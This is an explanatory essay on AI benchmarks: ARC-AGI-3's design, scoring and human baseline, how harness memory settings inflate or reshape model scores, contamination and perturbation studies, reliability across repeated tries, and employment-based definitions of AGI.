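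CompressARC, one of the prize-winning methods of 2025, starts with a random network of 76,000 parameters and trains it only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. By Chollet's definition this is impressive, because the network gains so much skill from so little knowledge and experience. But it can only do grid puzzles, and neither efficient learning nor a high score within one family of tasks is general intelligence.

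### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours, has up to five keys and an undo action, and can click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't matter.

For example, a game might have a key that moves a small square to the left. The player might find that the square can push a block, that a block in the right place opens a wall, and that going through the opening ends the level. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels combine things the player has learned.

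The designers avoid letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also require each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. As a practical check, they compare the programs needed to solve two games. If one program can solve both and is at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

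A player can also make progress on this kind of test by luck. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the winning program scored 12.58 per cent by learning which actions tended to change the picture and trying those in search of a solution. The designers therefore ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure that random play could not beat levels beyond the tutorial. They also decided to score players on both how far they got and how few actions they needed.

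### Scoring by actions

For each level that an agent finishes, its score is:

Level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the human baseline for that level. An unfinished level scores zero. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1 per cent. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent in official tests at five times the baseline, where finishing a level would score only 4 per cent.

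The technical report's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132 per cent, but its text gives 115 per cent as the maximum. The official scorer applies the cap after squaring, according to *VISTA* (2026).

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, so the easy early levels count least. Here is an invented game with six levels:

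| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 115% (156% before the cap) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 56% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 6 | 50 | Did not finish | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.55. Dividing by the total weight of 21 gives a score of 36 per cent, even though the agent finished five of the six levels. A second cap limits the game score to the finished levels' share of the total weight, here 15/21, or 71 per cent. Otherwise, an agent that was very efficient on the first five levels could score 82 per cent without finishing the last one. The overall result is the average score across all the games.

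Only actions that affect the game count. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, or consider thousands of possibilities, without penalty. The rule therefore measures how much a system gets out of each observation, but not how much computation it uses, which Wang's definition of intelligence would take into account.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco. They came for 90 minutes, played each game once, and received about $130 plus $5 for every game they solved. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took and uses the middle person's count as the baseline. If two people are in the middle, it uses the higher count.

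Until April 2026 the baseline was the second-best player. ARC Prize changed it because in at least one level a lucky early choice could save actions that a player without that luck could not make up, even with perfect play afterwards. At the same time it raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent, so that an otherwise excellent player could still get full marks despite one poor level. It estimated that the changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

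The 100 per cent human score that ARC Prize announced when it launched the games means only that at least two people finished each one. Its table for the 25 public games lists 342 attempts, of which 145, or 42 per cent, reached the end. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The hidden games are harder. A typical person who played each game once would therefore score far below 100 per cent.

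The baseline is demanding because it leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level, but it is lenient because the testers were paid for finishing games, not for finishing them in few actions. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, so a person who wants to know what a key does will usually just press it. A model that isn't penalized for thinking can be more careful with its actions.

### Scores from March to December 2026

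ARC Prize's standard harness gives a model very little help. The prompt tells it that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move. It gets no tools and can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. These are some of the best scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps for testing companies' models:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score with the standard harness |
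|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and the late July one from its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The December figure is from Faisal, who puts OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3 per cent. Other harnesses can give very different results. In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

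ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers both how Astra played and what it scored. With a harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels. It turned each unfamiliar game into a set of logical rules and invented a compact notation to track the game and plan its moves. So it was apparently working out how each game operated, unlike the programs in the preview contest that mostly tried one action after another.

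We should not conclude that Astra learns as people do. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that comparing action counts shows how efficiently a system behaves but doesn't settle its underlying ability to adapt. A person and a model could need the same number of actions for quite different reasons. Astra also cost more than the human testers. Its run with the standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid each tester about $130 for a session of around nine attempted games. Astra cost more at lower reasoning settings, where it thought less before each move but needed more moves.

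Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56 per cent on the games. Entrants have to use models that run offline. ARC Prize's $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

### A moving gap or another benchmark

All three versions have followed a similar course:

| Version | Released | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest) | 98.5% (several models, 2026) |
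| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, April 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |

ARC Prize expected to keep replacing its tests, because it wants to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, and that gap changes as AI improves. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. If this is right, each version of the test identifies something important that AI lacks, and a rising score shows that AI is acquiring it.

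The history of ARC-AGI-1 supports this account. For five years developers made language models larger without much improving their scores on the puzzles, and scores rose sharply only when models began to reason before answering. The same change made models far more useful for programming. The test had therefore revealed a real limitation that many other benchmarks missed. The Decoder's article *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* likewise describes the first two versions as saturated but says this took real advances in AI.

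A less favourable view is that any novelty test becomes an ordinary benchmark once people know its format. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After enough rounds, the test's hidden puzzles will resemble ones the model has practised, even if nobody has leaked them, and will have lost much of what Chollet calls their generalisation difficulty.

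ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to the first two versions of its benchmark, though it can't tell whether developers intended it or how much it raised scores. One piece of evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. ARC Prize gave the model only the numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning correctly referred to green and magenta. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

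Developers had reasons to prepare. ARC Prize knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that changed their priorities to work on the puzzles during the 2024 contest, and it heard of similar efforts at large companies. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all reported ARC scores when presenting their models.

ARC-AGI-3 is better protected. Only 25 of its games are public, and the 110 hidden ones are harder and deliberately different. ARC Prize keeps scores on the public games off its official leaderboard. To show how little such scores can mean, it published a program that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human games. The difference between the sets seems to matter in practice, as ARC Prize (2026) reports that a prizewinner in a mid-year round of the contest noted that results on public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

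ARC Prize is also right that a hidden set prevents developers from having a model memorise the games, but a model could still learn the format. After enough practice on similar games, it might try every key on the first level, look for a hidden win condition and try combining earlier rules on later levels. A person who had played eight of the games would know to do this too. Outsiders can't tell how much practice of this kind Astra or Fable 5.2 had.

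The contest entrants knew the format and built systems for it, and those systems scored 91 per cent on the puzzles and 73 per cent on the games. A high score may therefore reflect a great deal of preparation. However, Tufa Labs reported in the mid-year round that its gains came from better underlying models and the ability to see images, and that hand-made tools made its results worse. If preparation for the format fully explained the scores, we would expect such tools to help.

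Scores on successive versions also help to compare the two accounts. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8 per cent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from November 2026, scored 81.7 and 2.6 per cent. If success at the puzzles had come from a general ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, the models should have done better at the games. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, which the puzzles do not, so the models might have become much better at reasoning and still have lacked these other abilities.

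Both accounts are partly right. The puzzles and games have revealed weaknesses that matter elsewhere, and ARC Prize's own evidence suggests that familiarity with the format has raised scores. A system that scores well on ARC-AGI-3 must work out the rules of each hidden game, which is a form of flexible competence, but the score does not measure how far this competence extends beyond small games with fixed rules.

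ARC Prize takes a similar view of Astra. It calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have a narrow format, predictable mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Success at one family of games was never enough to meet that definition, although failure at them was good evidence that a system did not meet it. This gives ARC Prize a reply to critics who might accuse it of moving the goalposts, especially since it had presented its human data as a "receipt" for the claim that AGI did not yet exist.

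One weakness of Chollet's proposed sign of AGI is that designers who look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI will tend to find some, as long as the two have different strengths. They could also find tasks that are easy for AI and hard for people, such as choosing the longest route through points on a map, but nobody would conclude that people lack general intelligence. How much a new gap matters depends on what else a system that fails the test can't do.

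ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas, not just the application of known ones. The tasks may be hard to score because nobody can write down the acceptable new ideas beforehand, a point Deutsch made about explanations. It may also be hard to keep the tasks easy for ordinary people, unless an idea only has to be new to the test-taker. In that case, the designers would need to know what the test-taker had already seen.

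The first scores on ARC-AGI-4 will probably be the most informative, because they will come from models trained before their developers knew the format. A high score from such a model would be hard to attribute to preparation for the test. A low score would be less informative, because the designers will have looked for tasks that existing models fail.

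## Experiments that alter the questions or the software around the model

A high score on a set of puzzles may come from general ability or from practice on similar puzzles. To find out which, an experimenter can keep the model the same, change one thing about the test and run it again. If the score falls although the new questions are no harder, it must have depended on something particular to the old ones. Experimenters can also change the harness, the software around the model, which often raises the score.

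### New versions of old tests

Throughout the 2010s, researchers compared image-recognition programs on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the programs might have become suited to those particular images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing programs were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on these. But the ranking of the programs hardly changed, and the best programs did not lose the most accuracy, whereas we would expect them to if their developers had merely tuned them to the old images.

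Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were slightly harder. They had asked online workers whether each photograph matched its label, and when they used only the images that workers most consistently judged to match, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to errors in estimating how often workers judged each image to match, which left about 4 of the 12 points unexplained. A drop on fresh questions is therefore weak evidence of memorisation until somebody has shown that the old and new questions are equally hard.

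Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed an assumption behind each task and kept the rest the same. In one task, they asked language models to add numbers in base 9, where 25 + 36 makes 62 because we carry at nine instead of ten. In other tasks, a programming language counted from one instead of zero, or the knights and bishops in chess started in each other's places. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit sums in base 10 but got far fewer right in base 9. Across 11 tasks, the models usually beat chance on the altered version but did clearly worse than on the ordinary one. Wu and colleagues also asked easy questions to check that the models understood the new conditions. People would make more mistakes in base 9 too, although most adults who understood it could get the sums right with enough time and paper.

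Two experiments from 2024 used GSM8k, a popular set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Zhang and colleagues had people write a new test, GSM1k, with more than 1,200 problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, but the scores of the leading models of the time dropped little. The models that best predicted the text of GSM8k tended to drop more, which suggests that contamination had raised their original scores.

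In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the old problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. GPT-4o lost only 0.3 points on average, while the worst-affected model lost about 9. The researchers then added irrelevant remarks. In one problem, somebody picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Remarks like this lowered one small model's score by 65 points and that of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5.

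The irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect than the new numbers, but they also made the problems harder. Schoolbook problems rarely include useless information, so a child might also subtract the five kiwis. The models were easily misled, but that doesn't show they had memorised the answers.

### Whether newer models still lose marks

By 2024, the leading models had little trouble with new numbers, so later experimenters made more demanding changes. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues (2025) edited 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. One edit left the original solution method intact, while the other changed a detail so that the method no longer worked. With the second kind of edit, o1-mini scored about 16 points lower and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Some wrong answers came from applying the old method to the new problem.

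Other results from this period are mixed. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) reports that o1-preview did better than nearly all the students on a Dutch school mathematics exam. To rule out contamination, the researchers also gave it an exam that appeared months after its training data ended, and it again outperformed nearly all of them. But The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* mentions a medical study in which two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, failed on slightly reworded questions.

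On the Dutch exams, o1-preview also sometimes answered a question correctly the first time and incorrectly when the researchers asked it again. A single run of a test could therefore overstate or understate how well the model usually does.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) looks for the hardest test that a model can pass without a mistake. Its mathematics tests range from one-step sums to high-school problems. A reliable model will appear to fail if a benchmark's official answer is wrong, so the researchers first revised existing benchmarks to remove such errors.

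### Best and dependable performance

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but require the same skill. The models answered every question six times, without tools.

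A model's best performance on a group of questions is what it can do at least once, and its dependable performance is what it does every time. Suppose a model answers each of four questions six times and makes only one mistake, on the fourth question. It has answered 23 out of 24 correctly, or 96 per cent. If we pick four of its six answers to each question, at least one of the four must be right, so its best performance is 100 per cent. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers to the fourth question avoid the mistake, so its dependable performance on the group is 33 per cent.

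These are some of the results, averaged over all the groups:

| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 tries right | All 16 tries right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
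| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when all 16 answers had to be right. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

Failing one question in a group was only a weak sign that a model would fail the rest. When one of the 12 best models made mistakes in a group, it usually missed just one question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but seldom failed the other three. Something in that variant's wording or picture caused trouble for models from different companies, even though the researchers had checked that its logic matched the others.

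Models still sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one asked. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model missed a detail that the researchers had changed, and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. These were less than 1 per cent of all answers, although many of the questions, such as counting mugs, have no well-known version. Misreading a picture was a far more common cause, at about 73 per cent of wrong answers. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less before answering, its dependable score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones, so more reasoning apparently does little to correct a misread picture.

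Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one model answered it wrong at least once during the writing stage, so models should make fewer mistakes on ordinary easy questions. However, most of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions were not chosen because those particular models failed them.

People also made mistakes on these "easy" questions. Four people tried each original question once, with pen and paper, and the researchers kept only questions that at least three of them solved. On those questions, people were right 90.8 per cent of the time. If every attempt had an independent 90.8 per cent chance of success, someone would get 16 in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a person who understands one variant will tend to understand the others, but Kelly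 and colleagues did not measure it. Models are therefore less dependable than their single-try scores suggest, but we don't know whether they are less dependable than people.

People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical ones, while models showed the opposite pattern. A benchmark maker could therefore make either group look incompetent by choosing which type of question to include.

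These results give anyone who defines AGI by broad tests a reason to score reliability separately. Morris and colleagues and Marcus already require it. The results matter less directly for flexible competence, because a system could be good at learning unfamiliar tasks and still occasionally slip on easy ones, as people do. But anyone relying on it in a new situation would want to know how often it slips. According to Kelly and colleagues, work by Rabanser and others suggests that models' consistency on longer tasks has improved more slowly than their accuracy.

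### Changing what a model remembers

When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, the company was puzzled. The same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI examined its attempts and blamed two features of ARC Prize's standard harness:

- It threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans that had led to them.
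- Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part.

The model therefore had to work out the game again at every turn, and in a long game it eventually lost its early discoveries.

OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old parts of the record instead of deleting them. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. The model also wrote about a sixth as much as before. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, the model completed all six. OpenAI did not give a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

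The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3 per cent on the public games with the 30.2 per cent that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the hidden games, which are harder. Using the standard harness for both sets, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones. OpenAI's experiment shows that memory had a large effect on one model's score, but it doesn't show which company's model was better.

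ARC Prize made a fairer comparison in September, when it ran GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games with two harnesses. Besides the standard one, which kept only the model's own notes, it used a Provider Adapter that kept the model's reasoning between requests and used compaction. ARC Prize published the scores at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
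|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Raising the thinking setting from medium to maximum increased the score by 24 points with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. One explanation is that, without a good memory, Astra had to use its thinking to reconstruct what it had already worked out.

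The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none. At that setting the adapter had little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of its benefit presumably came from keeping a better record of the game.

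OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, including one from The Next Web, which later published Constantin's correction. The two models had been tested with different harnesses, so the change of model did not account for the whole difference. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, which is still a very large improvement.

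Later models show the same effect. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard harness, while ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent. It also lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent with the standard harness. *Results* doesn't name the harness for each score, but the higher scores presumably come from harnesses with better memory.

If so, the choice of harness also changes the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and loses by 2 with the other. Legg and Hutter's formula has a similar problem, since ranking two agents with it requires first choosing a reference machine.

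### Whether help from the harness should count

One argument for the adapter is that memory is part of any system people use. OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages that stay in the conversation, and ChatGPT keeps those messages. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, but we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't learn a new game. On this view, the standard harness is like the unfair tests Firestone describes, in which an outside limitation hides what a creature or program knows.

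ARC Prize chose a simple harness to make a model's weaknesses easier to see and to treat every company alike. If each company can choose its own software, a buyer won't know how much of its score the model would keep with different software. A developer could also put a solution into the harness, much as Evans put one into ANALOGY.

Even the standard harness has changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* describes a revision to the default prompt that explicitly invited models to carry information forward. No harness is neutral, because every harness needs some rule for what the model remembers.

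Other harnesses supply far more than memory. On ARC-AGI-2, a program from the company Poetiq made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its solutions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that this raised its score from 31 to 54 per cent. The cost rose from 81 cents to $31 per puzzle. They write that the harnesses of this kind they had seen were specific to one domain.

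The Schema harness produced an even larger change on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, where its developers reported a score of about 99 per cent from their own runs. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model turns the coloured grid into objects and the relations between them.
2. It writes a program to predict how each action changes those objects.
3. The harness checks the program against the moves already played, and the model corrects it when a prediction fails.
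4. The model tries out plans in its own copy of the game before it makes a move in the real one.

The developers first ran cheaper models or settings. If a game's score was below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This may be a sensible way to save money, but a second attempt can also raise the score by luck. The games were also public, so the developers could have adjusted the harness to suit them.

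Schema still tests understanding, despite critics' objection that it tests programming instead, because writing an accurate copy of an unfamiliar game requires a good deal of understanding. Scientists build simulations for the same reason. A stronger objection is that people chose the strategy. Deciding to write a simulator would be evidence of a model's competence, but because the instruction is part of the harness, the results show only that the model can carry it out.

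Notes can also carry knowledge from one system to another. The software company Agno let a small model read what a stronger model had learned from the games, and the small model's score rose from 37.3 to 96.4. That could be very useful to a business with many similar tasks. But the higher score is weak evidence that the small model can handle unfamiliar games, because the notes helped it much as a walkthrough helps a human player.

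According to The Decoder, Chollet replied to OpenAI that he would exclude any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but would allow general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies raises "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and costs.

This seems the right rule for testing flexible competence. Keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the game, so Astra still had to discover the rules and the goal. A harness built around the games may contain part of the answer, which can be checked by using the same harness unchanged on something else. The technology site Noqta describes a tailored harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one game and zero on another, so the harness evidently did not add a general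 ability to play such games. The contest winners at Tufa Labs found that tailored help is not always an advantage even on the intended test.

The rule doesn't settle what AGI is. Burnell and colleagues test whole systems, so they would probably count the memory Astra has in normal use. Hendrycks and colleagues would treat that memory as a workaround and still want to know whether Astra can store new information for weeks. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 can't show that it can, because a player doesn't need to remember anything from one game to the next.

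### Checking the rule behind an answer

A model may also get the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose every example in a puzzle removes the largest object, which always happens to be red. A model that applies the rule "remove the red object" will pass if the largest object in the test is also red. We can discover the mistake by asking for the rule as well as the answer, or by changing the colours.

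In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) asked models, including OpenAI's o3, to produce the final grid for puzzles from ConceptARC and state the rule in words. ConceptARC is a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles, each built around a basic concept such as "inside" or "on top of". The researchers judged whether the stated rule expressed the intended concept.

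When the models received the grids as text, some were as accurate as people, but their rules relied more often on accidental features of the examples and expressed the intended concept much less often than people's did. When the models received the grids as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, though in many cases they stated the right rule and failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with pictures.

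Neither check is perfect. A model's stated rule may differ from the process that produced its answer, and people can also solve a puzzle without being able to explain how. An unintended rule isn't necessarily bad if the examples support it equally well. The difference between the rules still matters because someone who has found the intended rule can probably handle new cases that the unintended one gets wrong.

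Later levels of a game provide those new cases. ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing ARC-AGI-3, along with their written reasoning. According to The Decoder, Opus won the first level of one game in 37 actions by acting on the theory that a click would teleport its character. The player was supposed to match shapes and push them, but the level was so simple that the wrong theory happened to lead to the exit. Opus treated the win as confirmation, kept clicking on targets in the second level, and never recovered.

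GPT-5.5, by contrast, often considered the right idea but kept listing alternatives, and it mistook one game for the arcade game Breakout. In another game, Opus learned early that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts to copy the target picture.

These recordings help explain the very low scores, but the harness may also be partly responsible. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 had to interpret each game afresh on every turn because it could not see its earlier thinking. If GPT-5.5 had the same difficulty, it may have failed to settle on a theory partly because it could not remember the ones it had formed. Separating these causes would require repeating the analysis with the model's reasoning preserved.

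### Practice on ARC-style puzzles

Training can raise a model's score by teaching it a test's format, as well as by letting it memorise individual answers. Gemini 3 Deep Think's knowledge of ARC's colour codes suggests that it had learned that test's format.

Earlier models were trained on benchmark puzzles more openly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* states that the version of o3 tested in December 2024 had been trained on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles are meant to introduce the format and basic concepts, but it complicates comparison with people, most of whom had not practised.

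*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes more broadly that ARC-AGI-1 could reward skill at one type of puzzle even though its purpose was to measure intelligence. Some teams in the 2024 contest trained their systems on large numbers of artificially generated puzzles. The contest limited the computing power a system could use during the test but did not account for the computing power used for training beforehand. The percentage of puzzles solved also ignores that training, whereas Chollet's own formula would count it against a system.

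A model that has solved a million generated puzzles may have learned ways to search for a rule that help with other problems. *ARC-AGI-3*, however, argues that reasoning models work well where their training gave them plenty of knowledge and reliable feedback, while people's reasoning has no such limits. That seems to overstate people's abilities, since they also tend to reason better about subjects they know. To test whether the practice helps more broadly, researchers could train two copies of one model, give only one of them extra ARC-style puzzles, and test both on the hidden puzzles and on unfamiliar tasks of a different kind. If the extra training helped only with the puzzles, it would have taught the format rather than a more general skill.

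Outsiders can rarely run this experiment, because companies don't release models with and without a particular part of their training. An easier experiment is to replace the colour numbers with unfamiliar symbols. The logic of each puzzle would stay the same, so a lower score would suggest that the model had relied on the usual notation. Giving people the same altered test would show whether the new symbols were simply harder to read.

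### What a change in score can prove

If a score falls after a fair change to a detail, the original score would not have held in a setting where that detail was different. This matters for both definitions of AGI, because a broad test is supposed to represent many tasks beyond its own questions, and a flexibly competent system is supposed to cope when details change.

It is much harder to prove that an ability is absent. When GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent, Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the model usually understood what was happening in a game but then failed to plan, and suggested that it could reach 50 per cent with better support from the software around it. Later that month, OpenAI's two settings nearly tripled its score on the public games. A researcher who had treated the standard score as proof that the model couldn't learn such games would have been wrong about at least some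 of them. A model that fails in base 9 or overlooks a mug may likewise succeed with more time, a clearer picture or a second try.

To show more convincingly that the model lacks an ability, researchers would need to see it fail under many reasonable conditions, including some chosen by people who expected it to succeed. Even then, the conclusion would apply only to that model with the methods tried so far.

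A stable score after one kind of change is also only limited evidence of flexible competence. Once researchers publish their templates, developers can generate thousands of altered problems and train on them, as they did with ARC puzzles. A model might then handle any change of names or numbers but fail on a new kind of change. Experimenters who want to measure flexible competence therefore have to keep their questions and some of their alterations secret.

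## Evidence from paid work and open research problems

Changing a test's details can show whether a score depended on them, but not whether the system could do a job. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...".

### The employment test

In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson made a similar proposal, which Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes at length. He suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines could do acceptably. His sample list included paralegals, dishwashers, roofers' helpers, tour guides and marriage counsellors. He expected some colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He answered that humans do all of them, so human-level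 AI should mean being able to do them too.

Nilsson's test covers more work than the definition in OpenAI's Charter but sets a lower standard. His test includes manual jobs and requires only acceptable results, while the Charter requires a system to outperform people, though only at "most" valuable work.

"Most" can refer to the number of jobs or to their economic value. Suppose an economy has 60 warehouse workers who earn $30,000 each and 40 lawyers who earn $100,000 each. A system that could replace only the lawyers would do 40 per cent of the jobs but 69 per cent of the work by value. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, counts by value in a later employment test that Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative" once it could pass for half of all jobs,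 weighted by money.

Nilsson later decided that machines only needed to be able to automate a job, because many present jobs would disappear anyway. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) suggests testing this ability with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for a lorry driver's licence. That would turn the employment test into a benchmark. MIRI expected an AGI to train itself for the exams, but a system could also pass because its developers had trained it for each one.

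### Whether a job is a list of known tasks

When a job consists of known tasks, developers can prepare a system for all of them, and a broad set of tests is a good way to measure progress. The system needs flexible competence if the job keeps presenting unfamiliar situations.

Most jobs mix routine and unusual tasks. Suppose an accounts clerk handles 500 invoices a month, and ten of them are odd, such as one for goods that never arrived. A system that can process only the routine invoices does 98 per cent of the tasks. If it also recognises the odd ones and passes them to a person, the company saves nearly all of the clerk's time. If it can't recognise them, somebody has to check all 500. The Charter's phrase "highly autonomous" suggests that nobody will be available to handle exceptions, which brings the definition closer to flexible competence.

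Jobs also change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways. A test based on last year's jobs would not include those combinations.

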